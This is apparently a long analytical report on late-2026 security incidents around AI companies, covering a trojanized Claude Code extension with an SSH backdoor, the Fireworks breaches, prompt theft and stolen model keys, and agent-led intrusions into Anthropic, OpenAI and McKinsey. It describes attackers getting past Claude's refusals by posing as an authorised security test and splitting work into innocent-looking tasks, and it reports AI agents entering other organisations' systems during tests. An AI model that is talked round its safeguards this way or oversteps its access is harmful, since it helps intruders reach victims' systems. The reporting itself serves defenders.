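Cursor's *Security notice*, published on the day of the attack, says the fake extension was available for roughly 11 hours, from about 2:27 a.m. to 1:35 p.m. Pacific time, and affected at most 5,000 users. The later report explains that these users requested certain cached versions that day and could have received the malicious copy, so fewer may have been infected. The first notice named only version 2.1.313, and Cursor later added 2.1.312.

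The extension first sent the attacker details of the computer, including its name, the username and the names of its environment variables, which are settings where programs often keep keys. Cursor's notice does not say that the extension sent the variables' values.

It then tried to set up a backdoor using SSH, a standard way to log in to a computer remotely. It added the attacker's key to the list of keys allowed to log in, and tried to turn on the SSH service and connect to the attacker's server so the attacker could get back in.

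The extension failed to turn on the SSH service on most computers because doing so requires administrator rights, which extensions normally don't have on macOS or Windows. Cursor also mentions errors in the malicious code. With the service off, the attacker could not log in, even with a key on the list. According to TecnoAndroid, the failure affected computers where SSH was not already active. Developers who had turned it on earlier, for example to reach an office computer from home, may therefore have been in much more danger.

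Even where the backdoor failed, the extension left behind the attacker's key and scripts that retried the connection about once a minute. Both remained after the user uninstalled the extension. Cursor published scripts to remove them, told affected users to replace their credentials, and had the attacker's hosting company shut down the server. Cursor does not report that the attacker logged in to anyone's computer.

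Cursor says the attacker did not reach its production systems, customers' code repositories, or the Cursor application and its updates. Cursor releases its application from a separate system, and the attacker did not get the keys used to sign releases. These are the company's own findings, although it hired outside forensics experts. Keeping the release system separate probably prevented a much larger attack, since an altered update to Cursor itself could have reached far more than 5,000 people.

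Nobody has reported that this attacker breached Anthropic's systems or that Anthropic made any mistake. Anthropic had not responded to a request for comment when CNA's *Cursor says up to 5,000 users affected by tampered Claude Code extension* appeared on 30 October. But *Cursor traces marketplace breach to stolen Fireworks AI credential* (Rojas, 2026) reports that, according to Microsoft, Anthropic had confirmed to Microsoft that Anthropic's systems were not compromised. Microsoft also found that its own extension marketplace and the Claude Code package on npm were unaffected. The fake extension carried the genuine one's identifier, so users had little reason to suspect it.

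### Two breaches at Fireworks

Fireworks, a supplier to Cursor, had two breaches in October, and Cursor does not say which one exposed its key. *AI company Fireworks says hackers stole data, billing info during October breaches* (Greig, 2026) describes the notice that Fireworks published on 9 November. The company discovered the first breach on 6 October and attributes it to a well-known criminal group that wanted money. On 23 October, attackers broke into an outside cloud provider that hosted Fireworks' research and development machines. The next day they used that access to run their own job on the machines.

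Fireworks reported wider access as the month went on. In its first bulletin, it said that someone had used internal credentials to read the environment variables of some customers' evaluation jobs, and that it had no evidence of access to models or training data. *Fireworks AI更新安全事件通报* (杨, 2026) reports that by 9 November, the data accessed included billing records, some customers' keys, parts of datasets and unfinished models' weights (the numbers that make up a trained model). Fireworks still had no evidence that anyone had taken the prompts and answers passing through its regular service. UNN's *Nvidia-backed startup Fireworks AI hacked for the second time in several weeks*, citing Bloomberg, reports that the attackers in the second breach accessed tens of thousands of files.

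Either breach could have exposed Cursor's key. The first fits well because it involved the theft of stored keys. But the development machines might also have held a key for reading training data, and the second breach came only five days before the fake extension.

Two other customers have confirmed that they lost data through Fireworks. One is Notion, which makes software for notes and documents. *Notion Customer Data Compromised in Fireworks AI Hack* (Arghire, 2026) reports that the attackers got transcripts of AI chats from fewer than 1% of its customers' workspaces. Fireworks was slow to establish what had been stolen. *Notion Confirms Leak of User Correspondence Due to Fireworks AI Hack* (UA.News) reports that Notion first heard of the incident on 2 November, nine days after the second breach, and at first believed that it involved only synthetic test data. Fireworks warned on 6 November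 that real records might be included, and the list of stolen data was final two days later.

Uber's drivers suffered the most serious confirmed loss of personal data, though they had no dealings with Fireworks and no way to protect themselves from its mistakes. Inc. Russia reports that Uber is notifying nearly 150,000 drivers about the theft of details such as names, addresses, dates of birth and licence numbers. Engadget's *Uber drivers' information stolen in a third-party hack* says that the attackers used stolen internal credentials, which points to the first breach. If that breach was the source, it reached customer data that Fireworks initially had no evidence anyone had accessed. But Uber's filing dates the hack to 9 October, the day Fireworks published its first bulletin, so it does not settle whether the first breach was responsible.

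### Why session records hold secrets

Thieves stole credentials from suppliers long before AI agents existed. *Wiz*, an April 2026 ITPro article, reports the security company's view that AI has given familiar classes of vulnerability more places to appear, rather than creating new ones. Agent session records are one such place.

Suppose a developer asks an agent why a program can't connect to its database. The developer may paste in an error message that contains the password, or the agent may open the settings file that contains it or run a command that prints it. In each case the password goes into the prompt, and the software may save it with the rest of the session, where people are unlikely to look for it.

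A company normally limits who can read passwords, but it keeps session records because they are useful to share. Engineers read them to find faults, analysts use them to see what customers do, and other companies train models on them. Software can remove many secrets before the records are shared by looking for the standard formats of well-known keys, but it will struggle with a password that looks like an ordinary word. Cursor's figure of 0.01% doesn't show how well its filter worked, because Cursor doesn't say how many secrets the records contained before filtering.

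Removing names from transcripts helps protect users' privacy, but it doesn't protect any keys in them, because a thief can use a key without knowing whose it is. Most of the stolen Notion transcripts had no author's name or workspace ID attached, but they still contained whatever users had typed, including any keys.

Attackers can also copy prompts as they arrive, even if no one stores them. The Hacker News' *OpenRouter Drops 3 Providers After Researchers Catch Months of Prompt Theft* (2026) describes an experiment by the security company Dragos. Between July and November, its researchers sent AI services about two million prompts containing unique web links and credentials. Each link or credential appeared in only one prompt, so anyone who used it must have read that prompt.

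The researchers found thefts at three inference providers, companies that run models for others, and none of the three knew until Dragos told them. In the largest case, the researchers had planted a couple of hundred Amazon cloud keys in requests to one provider. The attacker stole every request sent during several short periods in late October, including some that the provider had rejected before a model processed them. This suggests the attacker was copying requests as they entered the provider's system.

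Some of the stolen requests used a setting called Zero Data Retention, which is supposed to stop the provider from storing the prompt. HD Moore of Dragos wrote that "a privacy flag doesn't help when the attacker is already inside". Only the planted prompts are confirmed stolen, but they travelled alongside customers' requests, so the attacker almost certainly got those too. OpenRouter, which passes customers' requests to many providers, dropped three providers and removed its Zero Data Retention label from 125 endpoints, the addresses it sends requests to.

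Dragos also found leaks that did not require a break-in. Some sellers on a marketplace for AI services offered the lowest prices and recorded the requests they received. One of them, on a home internet connection in France, tried passwords from two of the prompts by hand. An unnamed Chinese AI lab opened links from more than half of the planted prompts sent to its models, including about two-thirds of those marked as not to be collected or retained. A customer who chooses a provider by price, or uses a gateway that chooses one automatically, may not know who will read the prompt.

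Dragos has not named the three providers, and nothing public connects them to Fireworks. Fireworks' statement that it had no evidence of stolen prompts may well be true. The experiment is still a reason to be cautious about such statements in general, because the three providers had not noticed thefts that began as early as July.

### What a stolen model key is worth

Developers who use a company's AI model through an API (an interface for programs) pay for each request, and an API key identifies the account to charge. A thief with the key can use the model at the owner's expense or sell access to others. Security companies call this LLMjacking.

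Help Net Security's *Stolen AI access leaves companies with cloud bills* (2026) reports on research into the resale of stolen AI access by Google's threat researchers and its security firm Mandiant. Some criminals steal the keys, and others run services that pool stolen access and sell subscriptions. One service, Jet Night, charges about $60 a month for supposedly unlimited use of advanced models, compared with $100 to $250 for a similar legitimate subscription. Google's researchers think it can make a profit at that price only with stolen keys. One criminal who supplied keys to Jet Night made more than 500,000 calls in under eight hours, leaving the victim with a bill of nearly $1 million.

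Wiz followed two keys that thieves had taken from one of the developer platforms breached in October. Infobae's *Una ola de ciberataques afecta a plataformas de inteligencia artificial* (2026) reports that someone tested each key within 30 minutes, with a single request from a home internet address. For the next few days, the first key received between 14 and 120 calls a day, probably to check that it still worked. It then received about 800,000 calls in 30 hours, and around 90% succeeded. Seven days after the theft, the second key received about 1.7 million calls in 13 hours, and more than a million succeeded even though the key had restrictions on its use.

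Wiz estimates that the two cases together cost over $100,000 at list prices. That is roughly 6 cents per successful call, while the calls in the Jet Night case cost nearly $2 each. Prices differ between models, and long requests cost more than short ones, so the number of calls is a poor guide to the bill.

The delay before heavy use gives the owner time to replace the key and avoid most of the loss. But the owner has to know about the theft first, and a busy company is unlikely to notice 14 extra calls a day. A spending limit caps the loss even if nobody notices the theft, but it can also cut off the company's own service in a busy month.

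The breach of OpenCode, an open-source coding agent, shows why attackers target the companies that store these keys. OpenCode's Console service holds a team's keys to models from companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, so that members can use the models without seeing the keys. This protects the keys from careless colleagues but puts many customers' keys in one place. On 16 October, an attacker got into an old system that OpenCode was shutting down. According to Infosecurity Magazine, the company said the attack affected 1.4% of Console users and that it had warned them all by email. Global Security Mag's *OpenCode breach exposes AI credentials, triggers unauthorized charges* (2026) cites users who reported unauthorised charges ranging from hundreds of dollars to more than $1,000.

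OpenCode called the breach part of a "large-scale distillation attack". Distillation means training one model on the answers of another, usually a stronger one, so the thief would have wanted the answers more than the free computing time. OpenCode has not said how the attacker got in, and no outside investigator has publicly confirmed its explanation. Simply reselling the stolen access would have produced the same kind of charges. Both explanations could also be true, since a company that wants to distil a model could buy access from a reseller. The requests themselves would be better evidence than the bills, because someone collecting training data would probably send long series of similar questions.

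An earlier breach, in May 2026, at Braintrust, which makes tools for testing AI applications, may have exposed its customers' model keys. SecurityWeek quotes Jaime Blasco of Nudge Security, who thought the affected keys probably belonged to firms such as Box, Cloudflare, Dropbox and Notion. Tools that test or manage models on a customer's behalf tend to hold the customer's keys because they need a way to pay for the models.

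Access to a model can also be valuable because the model is not for sale. In April 2026, unauthorised people used Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had restricted to selected users, through a contractor's environment. The OpenCode thief, by contrast, got free use of models that anyone can pay for. Like the Fireworks incident, this was a supplier failure, but it carried a different risk. If a developer restricts a model because it could help attackers, the restriction depends on the security of every contractor with access. The developer can at least close a contractor's account, but nobody can take back a model's weights once somebody has copied them.

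### The wave called Black October

According to TecnoAndroid, Wiz gave the name "Black October" to the attacks on platforms for AI developers, including Cursor. Others use the name much more broadly. Daily Dot's *Is AI Making Cyberattacks Harder To Stop?* describes forum users applying it to a run of breaches and newly discovered software flaws, some unrelated to AI companies. The Business Times' *Overwhelmed cyber firms turn away hack victims as AI-powered attacks surge* uses it for high-profile breaches blamed on attackers' AI tools. That article also reports that most of the 16 security, technology and insurance firms in a Reuters survey saw a dramatic rise in breaches in October. The survey suggests that the month was unusually bad, but it provides little evidence about whether the attacks were connected.

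Wiz's own, narrower list named nine platforms on 30 October, including Fireworks and the hosting company Northflank. Wiz later added five more, including Nvidia's Brev and Trigger.dev, which runs background tasks for developers. *AI-Linked Breaches Mount as WorkOS, Northflank, Trigger.dev Disclose Hacks* (Arghire, 2026) also reports a breach at WorkOS, which provides login systems for business software. According to Infobae, the attackers often looked for environment variables, especially model keys. But Wiz found no flaw common to all the platforms and too little evidence to blame a single group.

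The table separates the companies that have confirmed a link to Fireworks from the others.

| Company | What is known | Link to the Fireworks breaches |
|---|---|---|
| Cursor | Stolen session records and internal data, fake extension | Confirmed by Cursor |
| Notion | Stolen chat transcripts | Confirmed by Notion |
| Uber | Stolen personal data of drivers | Confirmed by Uber |
| OpenCode | Model keys exposed, users report charges | None shown |
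| Northflank | Told customers to assume the theft of all environment variables | None shown |
| WorkOS and Trigger.dev | Both disclosed breaches | None shown |
| RunPod | Unconfirmed reports on social media | None shown |

It is reasonable to suspect more links, but a shared motive explains the pattern well enough unless a stolen credential or a server ties two breaches together. Fireworks was the first platform in Wiz's list, the thieves took its customers' keys, and Cursor's case shows how a key from one company can lead to another. Wiz also found that the same program, with the same version number, had tested both of the keys it followed. But criminals share and sell tools, and different groups can independently decide that model keys are worth stealing.

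The harm at some platforms was severe. Zeabur, a hosting company, announced that it would close because of its breach. Northflank confirmed that some customers had reported unauthorised use of their model keys. Social media posts claimed that thieves had used keys stored at another host, Railway, to steal $371,000 in cryptocurrency, but nobody has independently verified this. HeadTopics' *October Cyberattacks Highlight Supply Chain Risks in Cloud and AI Infrastructure* says the attackers at Railway were after customers' model keys, but it is a weak source that gives the wrong year for the attack.

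### Breaking the chain earlier

The marketplace would have protected Cursor's users if it had compared each cached extension with the copy on Open VSX before delivery and rejected any that differed. A release-age delay would have stopped several of the package attacks, but it might not have worked here. The attacker altered cached copies of particular versions, which could have passed as old enough if the editor had calculated their age from the genuine release date. Neither control would have protected the data the attacker had already taken from Cursor.

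Replacing credentials regularly would have stopped the attack earlier. Most of the traces were from 2025, so the attacker was probably using credentials that had been valid for many months. If the credentials had expired after a day or a week, the copied records would still have been a privacy problem but would not have let anyone into Cursor's tools. Short-lived credentials take more work to set up, and some business software does not support them.

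Cursor could also have kept the credentials out of the records. Since the attack, it has started scanning all its code repositories for secrets and extended the scanning to other internal data. This helps, but it finds secrets only after they have been saved. Removing them before saving a session would be better. Better still, the software around the agent could add the real key when it carries out a tool call, so neither the model nor the record ever contains it. That would not help when a user pastes a password into the chat, so the records would still need a filter.

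The attack began with the key Cursor gave to Fireworks. Network Security Magazine's *Cursor Says Stolen Fireworks AI Key Led to Trojanized Claude Code Extension* recommends giving such keys narrow permissions, monitoring their use and replacing them often. This key was already read-only, which prevented the attacker from altering the training data but not from copying it. Cursor now restricts where its credentials can be used from, if its suppliers' systems allow it. If the key had worked only from Fireworks' machines, a thief elsewhere could not have used it. But the restriction might not have stopped the attackers in the second breach, who were running jobs on those machines.

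Deleting old records would have limited the data exposed in either breach. Fireworks needed the traces only while it was using them, and Cursor describes the exposed data as storage for "historical offline analysis". Cursor could have shared a small batch for each job and deleted it when the job was done. The attacker would then have found an empty bucket, or only the few records in use that week.

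## The intrusion at Anthropic and the speed of attack and repair

Cursor's attacker began with a key that a supplier had exposed. Cathedral, a security start-up, reached Anthropic's internal systems through suppliers too, but by exploiting flaws in business software that Anthropic used for sales and administration. Cathedral was testing under Anthropic's bug bounty programme and reported its findings in early October 2026.

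Nearly all the public details come from a 26 October Washington Post article by reporters who had read a draft of Cathedral's report. Inc. Russia, Yildirim's *Former DOGE Staffers' New Startup Claims It Hacked Anthropic* (2026) and 凤凰网科技's *前DOGE成员创办的AI初创公司称不到12小时攻破Anthropic内部系统* (2026) all draw on that article, so their agreement is not independent confirmation.

### Two accounts of the same intrusion

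Cathedral claims that its AI agents took less than 12 hours to find paths to sensitive information at Anthropic, including meeting transcripts, details of salaries and job offers, and messages on Slack, the company's workplace chat. Some of the messages discussed Anthropic's advanced models.

Anthropic confirmed that the researchers had entered a "limited set" of its sales, personnel and IT systems. These held business contacts at some customers and partners, and basic records of user accounts. Anthropic said the researchers did not reach customers' messages to Claude, the model's replies, the company's source code or its model weights. Anthropic's monitoring flagged some of the activity before Cathedral reported it, and the company shut off access the same day. It has found no sign that anyone else used the flaws.

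These accounts are mostly consistent, since an intruder can read a company's salary data and chats without having access to its source code. The intrusion still matters even without code or weights, because engineers discussing an unreleased model may write down ideas that a competitor would pay for.

The case is fairly good evidence that Anthropic's suppliers were easier to attack than Anthropic's own software, but weak evidence that AI agents are faster than people. TechRadar's *AI startup claims it hacked Anthropic in 12 hours* reports that human researchers failed for a few days before AI agents succeeded in less than 12 hours. But Yildirim attributes the story of the failed days to Anthropic, which says the researchers first attacked its own software and then turned to the outside business tools. UA.News' *Cathedral startup gained access to Anthropic data in under 12 hours* gives the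 same order of events. The agents may well have taken part in the failed attempts too. TechRadar also mistakes Cathedral's valuation of $1.4 billion for Anthropic's, so its version is probably less reliable.

The 12 hours also leave out the failed direct attempts, and perhaps the time Cathedral spent building and preparing its agents. If the direct attempts lasted three days, for example, the whole effort took about three and a half days.

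Anthropic's claim about detection is just as hard to interpret. Its monitoring flagged "some" of the activity, so it presumably missed the rest. The alarm might have come at the first login or near the end, and "the same day" could mean the day of the alarm or the day of Cathedral's report. The timing matters because a thief could copy a lot of chat messages in an afternoon.

### What outsiders cannot check

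Anthropic has not published the records of its own systems, and Cathedral has not published the records of what its agents did. Cathedral told the affected software vendors about the flaws but, for security reasons, has not publicly named the vendors. Withholding the names is sensible while a flaw is unfixed, but the vendors' other customers can't tell whether they were exposed.

Alex Stamos, the chief information security officer of Cognition, another AI company, reviewed Cathedral's findings at the Post's invitation, which was the nearest thing to an outside check. 凤凰网科技 reports that he considered the problem serious and thought that Anthropic could have managed its vendors better, although every company struggles with outside applications connected to its systems. However, the findings would not have shown him what Anthropic's monitoring had detected.

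The companies also disagree about Cathedral's conduct. Anthropic accuses Cathedral of breaking the programme's rules by not disclosing everything it did inside the systems. Cathedral wrote that it kept its access to data to a minimum, in line with good practice. Both accounts could be true, because a team can read very little data and still fail to list every system it entered, but the records would quickly settle the question.

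Each side benefits from its own version. Cathedral sells AI security tools to businesses and the US government, and three federal agencies have recently given it security contracts. A fast break-in at a famous AI company is good advertising for it. Its founders worked for the Department of Government Efficiency, the Trump administration's cost-cutting body, and one of them, Gavin Kliger, later became the Pentagon's chief data officer and was reportedly involved in the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic. Anthropic is preparing to go public and needs customers to trust it with their data, so it has good reason to stress how little the researchers reached. But its denials are specific, and it would look very bad if Cathedral could disprove one.

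An anonymous senior administration official argued that if "a bunch of kids" with a new company could do this, the Chinese might not be far behind. That description understates the resources of Cathedral, which has raised $160 million. But the inference is reasonable for business data, since a foreign intelligence service has more money and no bounty rules to follow. It doesn't extend to model weights, which the researchers did not reach and which a careful company would guard quite differently from its sales records.

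### Limiting what a supplier's software can reach

Anthropic couldn't repair a vendor's code, but it could decide what the vendor's software was allowed to read. A sales tool, for example, needs customers' contact details but has no obvious need for salaries or engineers' chats. Narrow permissions would probably have limited what Cathedral found, though nobody can say which permission mattered most without knowing the products and the flaws. Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs was therefore too pessimistic when he told TechRadar that a company's security can be no better than that of its weakest vendor, whatever its own engineers do.

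Another answer is to stop using such software for sensitive work. Jacob Coxon, who had publicly resigned from Anthropic the month before, criticised the company for relying on ordinary commercial software and objected to a private company developing dangerous technology from a Slack workspace. Moving research discussions to a separate, closely guarded system would be practical, but replacing every commercial product would be much harder. A payroll program written by a few busy engineers could easily have more flaws than one that thousands of companies use.

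Anthropic switched off the affected products and turned them back on only after the vendors had confirmed their repairs. Darin Fredde of Ridge Security credited the company for its response but wants someone independent to verify that the paths are closed. Cline told a researcher that it had revoked all its old tokens, but one still worked, which supports Fredde's case for independent verification.

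### Whether such speed is general

Three months before the Post's article, researchers at Hacktron AI broke into OpenAI. CBS News' *3 guys hacked OpenAI using a rival Anthropic model* describes them as three people at a small firm in India. They too were working under a bug bounty programme and came in through outside software, the product that runs OpenAI's public discussion forum. A fault in OpenAI's login system then let them into employees' ChatGPT and Codex accounts.

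Tom's Hardware's *Hackers breach OpenAI using Claude tools* reports that the hackers reached OpenAI's private code on 25 July and proposed a harmless change to prove they had access. They then stopped, and say they did not study or download the code. OpenAI fixed its side of the problem within 14 hours of their report and paid them $6,500. A criminal buyer would surely have paid more for a route into a leading AI company's code.

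The researchers wrote their attack program with Claude Opus 5 after attempts with the older Opus 4.8 had failed, which suggests that the model's ability made a difference. But people chose the target, delivered the attack and carried out the later steps by hand. In posts quoted by CoinGape's *OpenAI Hack*, Hacktron's founder claims that the break-in took less than 72 hours and that AI has cut some work of this kind from months to days. He is well placed to judge this, although his company benefits from the claim.

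A third start-up, CodeWall, reported an even faster result. According to ig.technology, it claims that its agent got into Lilli, the internal AI platform of the consulting firm McKinsey, in two hours. The agent could read and change the platform's database, which held millions of staff messages. It could also have rewritten the chatbot's instructions, so an attacker could have changed the advice that thousands of consultants received. The agent got in through SQL injection, an old database attack that programmers know how to prevent, using a flaw that a routine review should have caught.

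| Target | Testers | Claimed time to get in | Time to close the way in |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Cathedral | Under 12 hours, after days of failed direct attempts | Same day, according to Anthropic |
| OpenAI | Hacktron AI | Under 72 hours | Within 14 hours of the report |
| McKinsey | CodeWall | 2 hours | The day after the report |

These three cases can't show how long a typical intrusion takes. All three companies sell or research security, and none of them would publicize an agent that ran for a week and found nothing. Cathedral's failed days became public only because Anthropic mentioned them. The times also measure different things, since Cathedral counted the search for paths to data and Hacktron apparently counted the whole job.

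Real campaigns give a better idea of how often such attacks fail. Yildirim mentions a Chinese-speaking hacker who used agents running on DeepSeek and Claude Code against more than 1,200 websites and broke into more than 100 of them over several weeks, a success rate of very roughly 8%. Even at that rate, one person breaking into 100 businesses in a few weeks is a serious problem. It is unclear how much data, if any, was stolen.

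The espionage campaign that Anthropic disclosed in November 2025 had a similar pattern. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic says it has foiled the first-ever AI-orchestrated cyber attack* reports that Claude did 80% to 90% of the work in attacks on about 30 organisations. A person chose each target, reviewed the model's findings, and decided whether to go on to the next phase. Only a few of the attacks succeeded. SFist's *Anthropic Says Its AI Chatbot Was Used By Chinese Hackers* (2025) cites Anthropic's description of thousands of requests at the peak, often several per second, a rate no human team could match. After noticing the campaign, Anthropic spent ten days mapping it and banned accounts during that time.

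An attack at that speed also stands out, because two requests a second come to 7,200 an hour, and few employees use a system like that. A company can remove much of the attacker's advantage by limiting how fast one account can make requests, or by raising an alarm when an account suddenly reads hundreds of files. The attacker can slow down to avoid the alarm, but the attack then takes longer.

In its September threat intelligence report, Anthropic (2026) argues that people worry too much about AI inventing new attacks and too little about the rest of an attacker's work. Criminals can use a model to choose targets, sort stolen files and move between systems, which lets them attack more victims with fewer people. The cases above are broadly consistent with this view, because they mostly involved familiar flaws and the models reduced the labour of finding and using them.

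Such intrusions can come from AI companies' own agents as well as from outside criminals and researchers. Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI and Anthropic each disclosed that their agents had entered other organisations' systems during tests.

### From a published flaw to an attack

When a software maker publishes a repair, attackers can compare the old code with the new, find the flaw, and attack anyone who has not yet updated. This used to take skill and patience. If models now do much of this work, users have less time to install the repair.

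Hiner, in the newsletter The Deep View, reports that, according to the security company CrowdStrike, attackers go after 88% of known flaws within two days. The 88% is probably a share of the flaws that attackers used. It can't be a share of all known flaws, because attackers never use most published flaws. If researchers publish 1,000 flaws and attackers use 50 of them, 44 within two days, those 44 are 88% of the flaws used but only 4.4% of the flaws published.

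Even on this narrower reading, the figure matters for anyone who installs updates weekly or monthly. By the time they update, attackers will have had days to exploit most of the flaws they will ever use. But the figure doesn't show that AI made the attacks this fast, because criminals also share attack programs with each other and can exploit a flaw before anyone has published it.

The figure also shows why a release-age delay needs an exemption for security updates, like the one in Dependabot. Without one, the delay would leave a company exposed during the days when attacks begin.

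Repair can be slow even when a fix is available. OpenAI's forum software used an outdated component for processing images, and Hacktron's researchers say similar flaws affect many other programs that open the same kind of image. OpenAI closed the route into its own systems in 14 hours, but everyone else who runs such a component must learn of the problem and update their own copy.

The longest delay is often in getting someone to act, as it was with the flaw in Cline's workflow. Faster attacks make such delays more harmful, but a company can shorten them without new technology by having a person read the messages sent to its security address every day.

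### Finding the flaws first

Defenders can use the same models, and they have some advantages. They can read their own source code, test a program before anyone uses it, and protect every customer with one fix. Through Project Glasswing, Anthropic gave selected organisations access to Claude Mythos Preview so that they could find flaws before attackers did. It withheld the model from general release because it judged that Mythos could surpass human experts at finding and exploiting flaws.

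An Associated Press report carried by KIRO 7, *Anthropic's Mythos model found vulnerabilities in classified US government systems, official says*, describes a test that Anthropic ran with US intelligence agencies. An anonymous official said that Mythos had identified vulnerabilities in highly sensitive and secure systems. If so, the model can find flaws that earlier reviews of well-protected systems missed, which is a stronger result than getting into a forum or a consulting firm's chatbot. The official's anonymity makes it hard to judge how serious the flaws were.

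In June 2026, more than 100 security experts and executives said in a signed letter that the Mythos models were "quite good" at finding and exploiting flaws but "not uniquely good". Ortutay (2026), in *Cybersecurity executives urge the Trump administration to ease restrictions on Anthropic*, reports their view that Chinese models are only months behind the best American ones. If they are right, organisations with early access have a head start of a few months to make repairs before others can find the same flaws. The signatories wanted access to the models for their own work, so they had a reason to play down the danger. But many of them also use other models for security audits, so they have some basis for the comparison.

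They wrote the letter because the government had barred foreign nationals from using Anthropic's newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and Anthropic had taken both offline to comply. They argued that the order would do America's adversaries more good than harm, because it took good tools away from defenders while adversaries kept improving their own. The interruption to Fable 5, at least, seems to have been short, since Shaikh and Montaruli tested it in July. It still showed that a company whose defences depend on one developer's model can lose them suddenly.

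After a flaw is found, someone has to confirm that it is real, write a repair that breaks nothing else, and release it, and then users have to install it. A model can produce reports much faster than a small project can deal with them. Suppose a project receives 20 credible reports a week and its volunteers can handle five. After eight weeks, 120 reports are waiting, and any of them might describe a flaw that an attacker has also found. False reports make this worse, because a volunteer may spend as long disproving one as fixing a real flaw.

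Many projects have no private channel for even one such report, as Wang and colleagues found with the vulnerable workflows on GitHub. A programme that finds flaws in open-source software therefore also needs to help repair them, such as by sending a tested fix with each report or paying maintainers for their time. Models can draft these fixes, but a maintainer still has to read them, because an unwise change can do a lot of damage, as the pipelines at Cline and TanStack show.

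### When safeguards refuse the defenders

AI developers train their models to refuse requests that could help an attacker, and some add filters that block such requests. Hugging Face and OpenCode both complained that these safeguards blocked their staff's requests for help in responding to an incident. Someone investigating a breach has to read the attacker's program, work out which flaw it used and check which other systems have the same flaw. Much of this work is hard for a filter to distinguish from planning an attack.

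The model has little evidence of a user's intent except what the user tells it. In the 2025 espionage campaign, the attackers persuaded Claude that it was working for a security company on an authorised test, and split the operation into small tasks that looked innocent. An honest investigator would describe the work in much the same way. A more trusting model would help both attackers and investigators, but a more suspicious one would mainly hinder investigators, who don't have days to reword requests while an intruder is still inside.

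Developers have responded with access programmes, which check who the user is and then relax some of the safeguards. This is better than relying on the model to infer who the user is, because a developer can verify a company's identity outside the conversation. Hacktron's researchers had this kind of access to a version of Claude with fewer security restrictions, and they found a flaw that OpenAI could repair before a criminal used it.

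Such access needs protection because a thief who steals an approved account also gets the relaxed model. Unauthorised people have already gained access to Mythos Preview through a contractor. Developers can reduce this risk by limiting access to particular machines, recording how people use it and ending it when a job is finished.

Checking an applicant also takes time, which a company in the middle of a breach doesn't have. Large firms with security teams can apply in advance, but a small open-source project probably won't think of it until something has gone wrong. AI developers should therefore let an approved incident-response firm use its own access on a client's behalf. A team can also keep an openly available model ready on its own machines. It may be less capable than the best commercial models, but nobody else can switch it off, and the team doesn't have to send another supplier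 the stolen passwords and customer records in the evidence.
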